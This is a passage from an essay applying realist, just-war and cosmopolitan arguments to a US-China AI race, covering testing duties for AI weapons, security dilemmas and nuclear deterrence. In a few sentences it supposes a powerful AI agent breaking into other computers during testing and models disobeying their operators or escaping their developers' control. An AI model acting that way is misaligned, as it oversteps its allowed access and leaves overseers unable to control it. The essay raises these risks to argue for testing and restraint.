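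I think this reply clears Morgenthau of the charge of denying morality. But if "how does this policy affect the power of the nation?" is one question among several, answering it can't settle what a government should do. Someone still has to weigh that answer against the answers to the other questions, and that is a moral judgment. Kennan can reasonably say that officials have special duties because of their role, as doctors and lawyers do, but he would then be accepting Cohen's point that realists are arguing within morality.

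Another objection is that prudence can excuse anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, perhaps realism's greatest problem is its tendency to slip into an extreme version that accepts any policy that benefits the state, whatever it does to others. This can happen because the consequences lie in the future, the government controls the secret intelligence, and officials can always imagine a danger large enough to justify what they already want to do.

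AI makes this especially easy because the imagined dangers are so large. In the waiting-period example, officials who put the harm of a Chinese lead at more than 17 million American deaths, instead of 2 million, could reject the wait even if they gave foreign lives the same weight as American ones, and nobody could prove their estimate wrong.

Realists can point out that prudence has led them to oppose real policies, including popular ones. Morgenthau opposed the Vietnam War for reasons of power, law and morality, as Reichwein (2011) notes in *Rethinking Morgenthau in the German Context*, and Kennan opposed it too. Morgenthau later listed the failures of judgment behind the war, writing that officials had started from a simple picture of the world, refused to correct it, and used intelligence to make the facts fit the policy. His list is a fair test for officials who want to race. They should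 be able to name evidence that would change their minds about China and show that their intelligence agencies are free to report it.

Realists can also reply that governments abuse every moral theory. Leaders have called many unjust wars just, and an official who wants to break a rule can usually find an exception. This is true, but abuse is easier to see when the rule is fixed. If a law requires a company to wait 60 days and it waits 14, anyone can tell that it has broken the law. Under a law that requires only a "prudent delay", the company's lawyers could argue for years that 14 days was enough.

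Weber himself would answer that a responsible leader accepts the blame for the consequences of her decisions and doesn't use them as an excuse. Other people can hold her to that only if they know what she expected. A government that decided against a waiting period could record its estimates of each danger and the reasons for them, and have an official sign the record, which would give her more reason to be honest. A court or a legislative committee could then read it in confidence.

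That would not be enough against a leader who sincerely believes a wild forecast. Churchill's refusal at Tehran was a better protection because it didn't depend on any forecast. Weber and Morgenthau both left room for such refusals, but neither provided a list. A government that waits for a crisis to write one will do so when it is most afraid.

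## The just-war reply

Just-war theorists have asked since Augustine which acts a leader must refuse. Jeff McMahan (2007), in *Just War*, places them between pacifists, who hold that going to war is always wrong, and political realists, whom he defines as those who think morality does not constrain war at all. The theorists ask when a state may go to war (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may fight (*jus in bello*). Some now also ask how it may prepare for war, and this question matters most for AI because the United States and China are building their systems in peacetime. These questions are pointless if the realists are right, so just-war theorists have to answer the realists first.

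### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BCE an Athenian force landed on Melos, an island colony of Sparta that had tried to stay neutral between the two, and demanded its submission. In Thucydides' *Melian Dialogue*, the Athenians refuse to discuss justice, saying that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". They won't pretend that Athens deserves its empire, and they don't want to hear that Melos has done Athens no harm.

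The Athenian generals argue that people settle matters by justice only when both sides are under equal compulsion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that both sides must be subject to the same law, and no law bound both Athens and Melos. The generals also plead fear, saying that if Athens leaves a weak island alone, Athens's subject cities will think Athens is weak and rebel, so it has to keep conquering or lose what it has. The first argument sounds like Hobbes, who translated Thucydides into English, and the second like Mearsheimer.

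The magistrates of Melos answered that the right to appeal to fairness is "our common protection", and that Athens would need it too if it ever fell. They refused to surrender. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men of military age, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 colonists to live there.

One common reply is that the Athenians were foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that Melos was no real threat to them and that destroying it did not change the course of the war. That is a good objection to the policy, but it doesn't address the generals' principle that justice has no place between states. A shrewder Athenian could have accepted that principle and still spared Melos to avoid the expense of a siege.

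### Two meanings of "necessary"

Michael Walzer attacked the principle itself in the first chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* calls a "robust response to realism". He noticed that the Athenian generals spoke at Melos after Athens had chosen its policy, and that Thucydides does not describe how it made that choice. Walzer therefore asks us to imagine the Athenian assembly where the citizens voted.

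"Necessary" can mean inevitable, or it can mean indispensable to some end that people may choose not to pursue. At Melos the Athenian generals talked as if conquest were inevitable. A speaker in the assembly could only have argued that it was indispensable for keeping the empire, because his listeners were free to vote against it. They could also have asked whether Athens needed to keep the empire, or to rule every island so harshly, and whether destroying Melos would prevent rebellions or make the other islands angrier. He could have answered only with probabilities, which anyone could have disputed.

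No record of that debate survives, so Walzer uses an earlier one. Mytilene, an ally of Athens, rebelled in 428 BCE and joined the Spartans. After Athens captured the city, the assembly voted to kill all its men and enslave its women and children. The next day, many citizens regretted the cruelty of the decree, and the assembly debated it again. Cleon defended it as just punishment. Diodotus argued that killing so many people would not deter other cities from rebelling, and the assembly changed its mind.

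Realists can point out that Diodotus won by appealing to Athenian interests. Walzer accepts this but observes that the citizens asked whether the massacre was useful only because they already felt it was wrong. A great power in the middle of a dangerous war reversed its decision within a day, so the first decision can't have been inevitable. The case is much weaker evidence that morality can defeat interest, because morality and interest both favoured mercy in the second debate. Athens also went on to destroy Melos about a decade later.

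A structural realist might answer that Walzer has shown only that the Athenians felt free, and that anarchy may produce much the same results over the centuries whatever a single assembly decides. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to vote. Walzer argues that only historians can judge what was inevitable, because they look back after the deliberation is over. Even if a historian in 2060 concludes that the AI race was bound to happen, an official in 2026 still needs a reason to choose one policy over another.

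"We have no choice but to race" is ambiguous in the same way. If it means that racing is inevitable, recent decisions count against it. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, and nothing forced Washington and Beijing to open talks on AI.

If the sentence means that racing is indispensable, the speaker has not said what for. If the goal is to protect the country's independence, the speaker is pleading necessity and has to show that nothing safer than racing, such as guarding models against theft, would achieve it.

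People can switch between the two meanings without noticing. Someone might tell an engineer with moral doubts that the race will happen whatever she does, then tell an economist who doubts its benefits that the nation's security depends on it. The first statement is usually a forecast about the rival. Officials have to consider that forecast, but they still have a choice about how to respond.

### Whether moral words mean anything

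The generals also treated talk of justice as mere talk. Hobbes later supported this view by arguing that the names of virtues and vices have no certain meaning, because one person calls cruelty what another calls justice. If he was right, someone who calls the release of an untested AI model irresponsible is only saying that she dislikes it.

Walzer answers with Cleon's speech. The citizens thought the decree was cruel because it punished people who had taken no part in the revolt. Cleon replied that everyone in Mytilene had taken up arms, so there were no innocent people to spare. This was a factual claim, and it can hardly have been true of the children. Cleon and his opponents agreed on what cruelty was but disagreed about whether the decree was cruel.

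Military language works the same way. A frightened commander can call his retreat a "strategic redeployment", but nobody concludes that words about strategy are meaningless. If they were, we could not accuse him of incompetence.

The same is true of "defensive". A government that calls its AI programme defensive implies that its engineers are repairing flaws in its own networks rather than preparing to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Officials may be lying, but a defector or a leaked budget could expose them. Carr sees such language as a disguise. This also fits Walzer's argument, because the disguise would fool nobody if the words had no accepted meaning. Walzer thinks holding hypocrites to the principles they profess is the most ordinary kind of moral criticism.

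But people can share a moral word without agreeing that it gives anyone a duty. An atheist and a bishop may agree on what counts as blasphemy, though the atheist sees nothing wrong with it. An amoral realist could likewise admit that the massacre at Melos was cruel and ask why Athens should have cared. Walzer does not try to answer that question, and says in his preface that he will leave the foundations of morality alone and write about moral judgments people already make. His argument works against realists who say moral talk is empty, and against officials who condemn a rival's conduct and then say that morality has no place between states. It doesn't work against someone who never makes moral judgments about states, though such people are rare.

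David Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism*, complains that Walzer misrepresents realism. He says realists recognise the moral reality of war, but put the state's security and independence first because these protect its citizens. He also finds realist ideas in Walzer's own conclusions, such as the reluctant acceptance of nuclear deterrence, which rests on a threat to kill millions of noncombatants. Hendrickson is right about Morgenthau and Niebuhr, who never thought war was beyond moral judgment. Walzer even allows a state to attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", when it faces imminent defeat by an enemy as terrible as the Nazis. Walzer and the classical realists therefore disagree less about whether necessity can excuse a wrong than about how much evidence a government needs before it claims that excuse.

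### From national interest to permission

The philosopher Stephen Nathanson distinguishes the claim that morality does not apply to states from the claim that a state's only moral duty is to pursue its national interest. The second claim is easier to defend in public because it sounds like loyalty. But it would permit a government to treat foreigners in any way that helped its own people, and Nathanson points out that the government would have no duty not to attack enemy civilians.

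McMahan wrote about realism in the chapter "Realism, Morality, and War" (1996). In *The Limits of National Partiality* (1997), he gives a good reason why national interest alone does not make an act permissible. He accepts that people may favour their compatriots, since we can believe that everyone has equal worth and still have special reasons to help people related to us in certain ways. But he calls it "implausibly extreme" to say that a nation may do anything to others for its own benefit.

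He thinks most people believe that morality has two sources. We owe some basic duties to everyone, and our relationships give us further reasons that add to those duties without cancelling them. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education when a stranger's child needs the money more, but he may not push the stranger's child out of a lifeboat to give his daughter more room.

An American government has a special reason to seek benefits for Americans, but it still has to consider what its actions would do to everyone else. Strong patriotic feeling doesn't remove that obligation. McMahan argues that if caring more about some people were enough to justify favouring them, racists could defend their favouritism the same way. He also dismisses the view that only one nation may put its own people first, so neither America nor China can appeal to its own interests to settle which of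 them should slow down.

McMahan relies heavily on what most people believe, and a Hobbesian could object that they formed those beliefs under the protection of a government. But few people would change their minds about the lifeboat on learning that the ship had sunk outside any country's waters. The argument leaves open the harder question of how much extra weight compatriots should get.

### When a state may build the means to fight

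The question of just preparation for war, or *jus ante bellum*, arises before anyone has attacked. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) takes it from the philosopher Ned Dobos, who asks when, if ever, a state may create and maintain the ability to wage war. Cécile Fabre answers that a state may keep an army because it needs one to protect people from violent attacks on their fundamental rights. Harry van der Linden adds that a state must prepare in ways that minimise the risk that it will start an unjust war or fight unjustly.

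Fabre's reason for allowing armies also suggests a limit on them. It would justify defending a city against missiles but not building a fleet for prestige. It would not easily justify seeking a decisive strategic advantage, unless a state had good evidence that a rival was about to gain one and that nothing less would protect people from it.

Regan and Davidovic think states may develop AI-enabled weapons to protect their populations, since other states are interested in them too. They mean weapons that use AI in the targeting process, including systems that only advise a human. A soldier who makes the final decision to fire still depends on what the system has shown her. They worry that these weapons tend to fail outside the conditions their designers planned for, and often give no explanation for their recommendations that an operator can understand. An enemy may also be unable to tell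 whether a drone crossed a border on purpose or by mistake, and may assume the worst.

AI has improved enormously since 2023, so today's weapons may cope better with unfamiliar conditions. But Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that adversaries can still manipulate even the most advanced systems. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

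#### Testing before deployment

The first duty Regan and Davidovic impose is to test a weapon rigorously and review whether it can comply with international law. Testers have to verify that the weapon meets its specification and validate that the specification serves the user's purpose. A system that recognises every truck, as its specification requires, passes verification, but it fails validation if the army needed it to tell military trucks from ambulances.

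No one can test an AI weapon in every situation where it might be used. Regan and Davidovic therefore want the army to repeat some tests when it moves a weapon to a new environment, and to use data from real conditions, not simulations, for the most dangerous uses. They also recommend introducing weapons gradually, much as hospitals give trainee doctors more independence as they gain experience. They want testers to compare each weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job. That may be the most demanding requirement in practice, because sometimes the right choice will be not to use AI.

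#### Avoiding a security dilemma

The second duty is to develop AI weapons in ways that don't frighten other states into deploying their own without proper tests. A government could test every weapon perfectly and still fail in this duty. Regan and Davidovic give five reasons why AI makes a security dilemma more likely:

1. Whether a weapon uses AI depends on its software, which other states can't see from outside.
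2. AI develops so quickly that an accurate assessment of a rival soon goes out of date.
3. AI has so many uses that a state can hardly work out all the ways its rival might use it.
4. States have little experience with AI weapons, so they lack the shared understanding of risks that helped the Cold War powers negotiate limits.
5. Weapons that act at machine speed seem to favour the attacker, so each state fears that it will have no chance to respond if it waits.

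The first remedies in the just-war reply concern language. A state should not claim that AI gives it a decisive advantage or announce that it is in an arms race, though it may signal enough strength to deter an attack. By this standard, the White House should not have announced a race for global dominance. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the AI race may be more rhetoric than reality, and that companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threats. Unlike earlier weapons, AI influences what armies decide to do as well as what they can do, and the paper warns that armies could give up control for the sake of a race that is partly imaginary.

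Regan and Davidovic also want states to reassure each other by promising publicly to deploy only weapons that are reliable and lawful. They cite the US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, and describe public commitments to testing as a "costly signal". That seems too generous, because a state gives up little until keeping its promise delays a weapon. China would learn more from seeing the Pentagon hold back a system that had failed its tests.

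States could go further by agreeing on definitions, publishing their testing procedures and explaining to each other how to shut a system down safely. Later they might let outsiders observe a weapon without seeing its algorithms, keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, and promise not to put AI in their nuclear weapon systems. The agreement announced after the Shenzhen summit is a norm of this kind, though each army would find it more reassuring if it could check what the other was doing.

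### From weapons to general-purpose AI

Regan and Davidovic write about weapons, but in a footnote they acknowledge that rivals may also find general-purpose AI threatening. They suggest that AI built for weapons may cause more worry. For the most powerful systems, the opposite now seems more likely. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in any computer network could frighten a rival far more than a drone with slightly better aim.

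Their case for avoiding a security dilemma is therefore at least as strong for general-purpose AI. A missile with AI inside still looks like a missile, but a data centre can look the same from outside whether it serves hospitals or military hackers, and the same model may serve both.

The testing duty is harder to transfer. Validation depends on knowing what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and nobody can list all the places where people will use it. Testers can instead look for particular dangers, such as the model disobeying its operators or helping someone make a biological weapon. Gradual deployment transfers more easily, because a company can give a model to a few users, or limit it to a few tasks, before releasing it widely.

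Regan and Davidovic require tests before deployment, which makes sense for a missile that stays in storage until someone fires it. But a powerful AI agent might break into other computers while its developers are still testing it or using it for their own research. The duty would then have to begin earlier, with limits on what the model can reach during training and tests.

Private companies build most of these models, so a state would have to meet part of its duty by regulating them. Some of the worst accidents could happen without any war. If a carelessly released model helped a terrorist spread a disease, the victims would have a complaint against those who released it. That complaint would rest more on the basic duty not to endanger strangers, which McMahan thinks we owe to everyone, than on any special principle about preparing for war.

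### Whether the careless state wins

A realist will answer that these duties give an advantage to whichever state ignores them. Suppose two states develop the same weapon. One tests it for six months, while the other deploys it immediately and uses it to threaten its neighbours. The careful state is weaker for those six months, and if it has explained how to make such weapons safer, it has also helped its rival. Regan and Davidovic admit that sharing safety information could strengthen an adversary, but they think a state has to weigh that danger against the danger of leaving the adversary with unreliable weapons.

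Just-war theorists can reply that unsafe weapons also harm their owner. An untested system might fire on its own side's troops, obey an enemy who has learned to deceive it, or start a war that neither government wanted. Regan and Davidovic note that states normally have their own interest in testing weapons, because they want to control them, but that fear of a rival weakens it. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar worry about general-purpose AI: a race to the bottom on safety could leave even the winner unable to control what it had built.

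The strength of this reply depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose officials think there is a 1 in 100 chance that a rival will attack during the six months of testing, and that the untested weapon would deter half of these attacks. They also think there is a 1 in 50 chance that the untested weapon will start a war by mistake. Deploying it early would prevent a war in 1 case out of 200 and cause one in 4 out of 200, so even a government that cared only about its own country should finish the tests.

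If the chance of an attack were 1 in 5, early deployment would prevent a war in 20 cases out of 200 and still cause one in only 4. The realist would then have a strong case for deploying early. A just-war theorist could still insist on deploying the weapon gradually, at first only for jobs it had done well in tests, such as shooting down missiles over the open sea.

The reply also covers only faults that harm the weapon's owner. A weapon that nearly always hits enemy tanks but often mistakes foreign ambulances for army trucks may serve its owner very well. A government that cared only about its own country might not pay to fix it, so the duty to fix it has to rest on what the government owes the people in the ambulances. Fulfilling that duty could put the government at some disadvantage, but Britain and the United States also accepted some risk when they spared Germany's officers after the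 war.

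## The cosmopolitan reply

Cosmopolitans hold that a government owes something to the people in a foreign ambulance because every person has equal moral standing and duties of justice cross borders. Caney points out in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) that someone can believe this without wanting a world government. A cosmopolitan might prefer a world of separate states because she thinks people live best that way.

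Cosmopolitans also have a detailed answer to the argument from Hobbes. In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1979) divides that argument into two premises and rejects both. The first is the factual premise that relations between states resemble Hobbes's state of nature, so no state has an overriding interest in following moral rules. The second is that a moral rule binds someone only if following it serves their long-term interests. Beitz assumes that morality binds individuals and argues that nobody who accepts this can consistently exempt states. He doesn't try to refute people who reject morality altogether.

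### Four conditions for a Hobbesian world

Beitz argues that international relations resemble Hobbes's condition only if four things are true:

1. States are the only actors that matter.
2. States are roughly equal in power, so the weakest can defeat the strongest.
3. Each state can run its internal affairs independently of what other states do in theirs.
4. No state can rely on others to keep rules unless a superior power enforces them.

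He thought all four were false in 1979.

Unlike the people in Hobbes's state of nature, states have some lasting associations that could calm their quarrels. Beitz notes that regional organisations have helped to settle conflicts without violence. States also contain groups that can act for themselves across borders. His examples are multinational corporations and middle-level officials who work with their counterparts abroad, both of which have influenced foreign policy. He does not claim that such groups always make peace more likely.

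AI companies are a much stronger example than any he had. They build the most powerful models, and a great power's foreign ministry now responds to their chief executives' statements. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, calls Silicon Valley's technology giants the "true ground zero" of the race and urges middle-sized countries to deal with them directly.

Capri, who teaches business in Singapore, also blames these companies for much of the speed of the race. They compete with each other at least as hard as governments do, and he thinks Palantir and others have built their businesses to exploit the rivalry between America and China. So the companies show that states are not the only actors, but they don't make the world calmer. Governments could also take control of them. If Washington ran the leading American laboratories as a new Manhattan Project and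 Beijing did the same with its own, AI would fit Hobbes's picture much better than it does now.

Beitz argues that Hobbes's argument depends on rough equality for two reasons. Equality prevents anyone from ruling the rest, and it makes the first step towards peace too dangerous for everyone. But a strong state can often take that step without risking ruin. It may therefore have a duty to change the conditions that make restraint dangerous, even if weaker states have no such duty. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that nuclear weapons make states more equal because all states are vulnerable to attack. Beitz replied that most states would never have these weapons, and that states differ greatly in their ability to retaliate.

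Power in AI is very unequal. According to Capri, the United States and China together had more than 70 per cent of the world's AI investment, 61 per cent of its AI talent and 80 per cent of its breakthrough research in 2025. Neither country has to worry that Kenya will build superintelligence first, so neither can use Hobbesian fear to justify trying out an untested model there.

The plea is much stronger between the two leading powers. Each has nuclear weapons and is the other's only close rival, so neither is much reassured by the weakness of everyone else. AI could also reduce inequality of power by making the weak more dangerous. Like Hobbes's weakest man, who can still kill the strongest, a small state or terrorist group might use AI to engineer a disease that devastated a superpower. A decisive strategic advantage would make power less equal, but fear of it could make the years beforehand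 closely resemble Hobbes's state of nature.

Independence matters because two states that don't need each other have less reason to cooperate. Beitz pointed out that governments could no longer control inflation or keep people in work without help from abroad, and that they had built institutions such as the International Monetary Fund partly for this reason. These states could gain together or lose together.

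AI supply chains connect rivals in a similar way. American companies design most of the leading AI chips but have relied on factories in Taiwan to make them, and those factories rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. So far, neither the United States nor China makes everything it needs.

States can also use dependence as a weapon. Beitz observed that oil producers can withhold oil to make other countries change their behaviour. The United States does the same when it restricts sales of AI chips to China, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of some rare earths. Beitz considered the objection, which goes back to Rousseau and which a Hobbesian might raise, that dependence gives states more to fight about. He answered that violence often brings losses that are too great or destroys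 what a state hoped to gain. An army that captured a chip factory in Taiwan, for example, would soon need spare parts, chemicals and engineers from countries that opposed the invasion.

This protection may not last. Both governments are paying companies to make more chips at home, and each new restriction gives the other side a reason to spend more. If they succeed, they will come closer to the independence that Hobbes's argument assumes. But they would still depend on each other to be careful, because a dangerous model can harm people far from the laboratory that trained it. A country's testing rules therefore also concern people elsewhere.

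The last condition is that states can't expect others to keep rules without a superior power to enforce them. Beitz replies that habit can also give states this confidence. In 1979 states followed postal, trade and diplomatic rules without a world police force. They could also punish an offender with embargoes or by refusing to share information and technology. Those rules are fairly easy cases because following them carries little risk of conquest, and a rule limiting AI would require much more trust.

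Beitz accepts that war remains a danger and that international institutions are weaker than domestic ones. He places international relations somewhere between Hobbes's state of nature and life under a government. He concludes that some rules bind states even if all duties rest on self-interest, because states share interests and can often expect others to comply. That is convincing for trade and public health. But the rivalry between the two AI leaders is closer to Hobbes's state of nature than most of the relations Beitz described, so this part of his argument is weakest in the case realists would most want to test.

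### A state is not a person

The other half of Beitz's case would hold even if all four conditions were true. Hobbes excuses people from following rules when doing so would get them killed, because each person has a right to stay alive. Realists excuse states on the same grounds. But a state is a territory, a government, an economy and a way of life as well as a group of people, and it isn't obvious how much of this a right of self-preservation covers.

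The excuse is most plausible when an enemy would kill a state's inhabitants. It is less plausible when the enemy would only take territory, since people often survive a change of borders, and even less plausible when only the government is in danger. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, adds that on Hobbes's own account people could take a state apart and reassemble it to restore peace after an invasion. Germany lost its government in 1945, spent four decades as two states and reunited in 1990, whereas a person could not survive being divided.

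Beitz infers that a state's survival matters for the sake of persons. To find rules for states by Hobbes's method, we should imagine people of many nationalities choosing those rules, each wanting to stay alive. Where they couldn't expect others to comply, they would let a state put its own interests first only as far as necessary to protect lives, and foreigners' lives would count for the same reason as citizens' lives.

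An official who says that America or China must win the AI race to survive should therefore explain what its people would lose if it came second. If the rival would use its lead to kill them, the official has a strong case. If the rival would only dictate their country's trade policy, they would still lose something important, but the official would have to weigh that loss against the danger that a faster race creates for everyone, including people in the rival country.

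A realist can correctly object that conquered people often do lose their lives, as the men of Melos did, and that people care about governing themselves. Beitz agrees that people have claims against an invader who spares their lives, but he bases those claims on rights other than self-preservation. In an afterword to the 1999 edition, he gave more attention to the value people place on their own political traditions, which outsiders can damage even when they mean well. Independence can therefore matter a great deal to people, and be worth some risk, without giving a government the unlimited excuse that Hobbes gives someone about to die.

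Beitz also denies that duties come from self-interest. Most of us think we should not cause unnecessary suffering, and should save a stranger's life if the sacrifice and risk are small. We may expect other people to do the same for us, but that isn't our reason for doing it. Self-interest also can't explain why anyone should obey a rule when they could cheat and still benefit from everyone else's obedience. In his view, thinking morally means treating one's own interests as one set among many, and choosing on grounds an impartial person could accept.

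He concedes to Hobbes that in a sufficiently dangerous world, even an impartial person might conclude that each state should look after itself, because restraint would achieve nothing and leave people exposed. She would then give the same advice as Hobbes, but she would have reached it by counting foreigners' lives too, and she would have to change it once she found a way to protect her own people at less risk to others. A government that followed only its own interests would have no reason to look for such a way.

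Nearly all realists think murder is wrong at home, so they have to explain what changes at the border.

### Caney and the search for a relevant difference

Caney starts from the reasons people usually give for rights within a country. A government shouldn't release a lethal AI model among its own citizens, because they can suffer and have lives they want to lead. The same is true of foreigners. A person's nationality adds nothing to the reason for not poisoning her. So a realist who accepts the duty at home needs to find some other difference between citizens and foreigners that would cancel it abroad.

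One possible reason to exempt states from moral constraints is the special duty that leaders have to their own people, which Kennan relied on. Caney answers that leaders of trade unions and churches have similar duties to their members, and these don't entitle them to kill outsiders or take what isn't theirs. A duty that all these institutions share can't explain why states in particular would be exempt.

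Another candidate is competition. Kenneth Waltz and others argue that a state that doesn't pursue its own interests will suffer for it. Caney replies that powerful states can afford to do some things for others. He cites the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who estimated in 1999 that the United States could cancel the debts poor countries owed it at a budgetary cost of only $600 million. This would have helped a lot of people and left American power almost unchanged. Like Mearsheimer's example of Rwanda, debt relief is an easy case, since an AI lead may matter much more to a state's security than $600 million does.

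The most interesting candidate is reciprocity, the idea that a state owes restraint only to those who show it, which Caney discusses in connection with war. If one army starts killing civilians, a realist may say that the other army no longer has to spare them. But the civilians who would die in revenge are different people from the soldiers who committed the crime, and they did nothing to lose their protection. Reciprocity seems fairer between two boxers, because the one who gets hit below the belt in return is the one who did it first.

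Suppose a Chinese company releases a model without testing it properly, and the model helps someone start an epidemic in America. The American government may punish the company, defend itself and trust China less in future. It may also decide that some forms of restraint no longer achieve anything. But a Chinese farmer who had no part in the release has as strong a claim as before not to die because of a carelessly released American model.

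### Carr and the charge of fearmongering

E. H. Carr, the British historian, would have distrusted this appeal to impartiality. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), he argued that a group's interests determine what it regards as moral, so principles that sound universal are those of the dominant group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that countries satisfied with the existing order call it just and preach peace, much as a ruling class wants peace at home, while dissatisfied countries call the same order unjust and prepare for war. Carr might have said that the impartial point of view reflects the comfortable position of academics at American universities.

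China made a similar complaint in September 2026. Over one weekend, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called on AI companies to slow down their most advanced work. Amodei also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. That Monday, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

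Carr could easily have explained the Americans' behaviour. All three run companies in the leading country, and if everyone slowed down equally, the leader would probably stay ahead. Amodei has also said that America has other ways to slow China down, so Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that his warnings serve American interests.

But Carr's suspicion applies to China as well. Guo called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI for everyone's benefit, and a country that is trying to catch up has much to gain from openness. His government also has its own fears about AI, which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described in an essay published the day before Guo spoke. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises the essay. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, and then about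 cyberthreats. He didn't mention human extinction. These worries are convenient for a government that wants to control what its citizens read, but deepfakes and cyberattacks are real.

American warnings deserve the same treatment. A company that sells a vaccine profits when people believe the vaccine works. That is a good reason to check the company's trial, but the trial may show that they are right. Similarly, we can test whether a model helps people make weapons or disobeys its operators, whatever Amodei stands to gain from the answer.

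Against Carr, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that politicians' misuse of universal values doesn't show that there are none. If it is wrong to endanger strangers for a small gain, it is still wrong when the person who says so owns shares in an AI company. Carr could answer that he was explaining where all moral beliefs come from, including sincere ones. But explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't settle whether it is true, and Carr's explanation would apply equally to his own view that dominant countries exploit their position.

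Carr didn't hold the extreme view consistently. He admitted that pure realism "can offer nothing but a naked struggle for power", and he accepted that people need some principles that different cultures can share. His judgment of Nazi Germany also suggests that someone who treats all moral language as the same disguise will find it hard to see when one government is much worse than another. He wrote about Germany as if it were a country like any other, and expected that if it came to dominate Europe it would talk about international solidarity just as the Western powers did.

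Carr's suspicion is still useful as a precaution. In the 1999 afterword, Beitz separates realists who deny that morality has any weight in foreign policy from those who warn that governments often apply it badly, and he thinks the warning contains an important truth. Read as a warning, Carr's argument gives us a reason to ask who gains from a proposed rule. From the impartial point of view, we can ask whether people who favoured neither country would accept it. They would probably reject a slowdown that kept America permanently ahead, but they might accept one with equal limits and a fair way for China to catch up in medicine and industry.

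## Would losing the AI lead threaten a state's survival?

Beitz's argument implies that officials should say what their people would lose by coming second in AI. Realists should explain this too, because the Hobbesian argument, the structural argument and the plea of necessity all assume that losing the lead could destroy a state. An amoral realist doesn't need this assumption to claim that states owe each other nothing, but she still needs it to explain why a government should hurry.

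### Existence, security and rank

A state that falls behind might lose its existence, its security against coercion, or its rank. Poland lost its existence in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left of its territory. Finland kept its elections and army during the Cold War, but it lacked full security against coercion and avoided foreign policies that might provoke the Soviet Union. Britain lost only its rank in the twentieth century.

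The argument from survival clearly covers a loss like Poland's. Whether it covers coercion depends on what the stronger state demands. Under Mearsheimer's broad definition, a state that took orders on everything would not have survived, but one that signed a bad trade deal under pressure would have. The argument is weakest for a loss of rank, because the second most powerful state still governs itself. A realist can argue that lower rank leads to coercion and coercion to conquest, but each step is a forecast that needs its own evidence. Nearly every country already ranks below the United States, and most are in no danger of disappearing.

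American politicians use all three losses to argue for developing AI quickly. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote Vice President Vance's worry that Americans who paused for safety could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which is a fear about independence. They also quote Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Most of Schumer's list is about rank. A country with worse universities than its rival has a serious problem, but it still exists as a state.

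Some advocates of a large American lead hardly argue from national survival. Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, wants the United States to extend its advantage over China as far as it can. He expects that a China with nearly equal AI would start a race to the bottom in the norms for automated warfare, surveillance, genetic engineering and safety. He may be right, and those norms matter to everyone. But a country can fail to get the norms it wants on genetic engineering and still be independent. His case for racing is therefore a moral one, much like Aschenbrenner's, and he has to defend it against other moral considerations.

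### How a lead could become dominance

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller lists four powers that advocates expect AGI to give a state: attacks that other states can't stop, defences that make the owner invulnerable even to nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and information tools that can reprogram a rival's politics. The first two could threaten a rival's existence directly. Economic growth would mainly affect how states rank against each other, unless the leading state could turn its wealth into military power that its rival couldn't resist. The information tools could end a country's independence without an attack if they worked well enough to let another state choose its government.

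A lead of a few months might produce these powers if AI sped up its own development. Suppose one country is three months ahead when AI starts doing its research ten times as fast as people do now. In the next three months, that country would make as much progress as it now makes in 30. Its rival would then reach the point where the leader's research sped up. The two would still be three months apart, but the gap in what their systems could do would be about ten times larger. At the pace of recent years, that is roughly the gap between the models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026.

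A rival three months behind would still reach the same capability, unless the leading state had used those months to do something the rival couldn't reverse. The argument therefore depends heavily on the nuclear deterrent, which normally protects a weaker state while it catches up. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI could remove that protection, although it concludes that states should not race. AI might combine intelligence data well enough to find a rival's missiles and submarines, or direct fast autonomous weapons against the systems that send launch orders. The rival's leaders could then have to choose between obeying the leading state and fighting a war they would probably lose.

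Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims that advocates of racing often treat as one. The first is that AI could in principle give a great power a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have this advantage. The third is that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment, and the fourth is that trying to get it is the best US policy even after rivals react.

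A government that argues from survival doesn't need the claim that American dominance is good, but it has to show that China could realistically gain such an advantage and that racing is the best way to prevent it.

### Fearon on nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, another political scientist, argues in the same volume as Mueller that AI is unlikely to let any state conquer a rival that has nuclear weapons and looks after them properly. Before 1945 a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that requirement, so a much weaker state can make invasion too dangerous. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it hasn't been able to invade North Korea safely or make it give up its nuclear programme.

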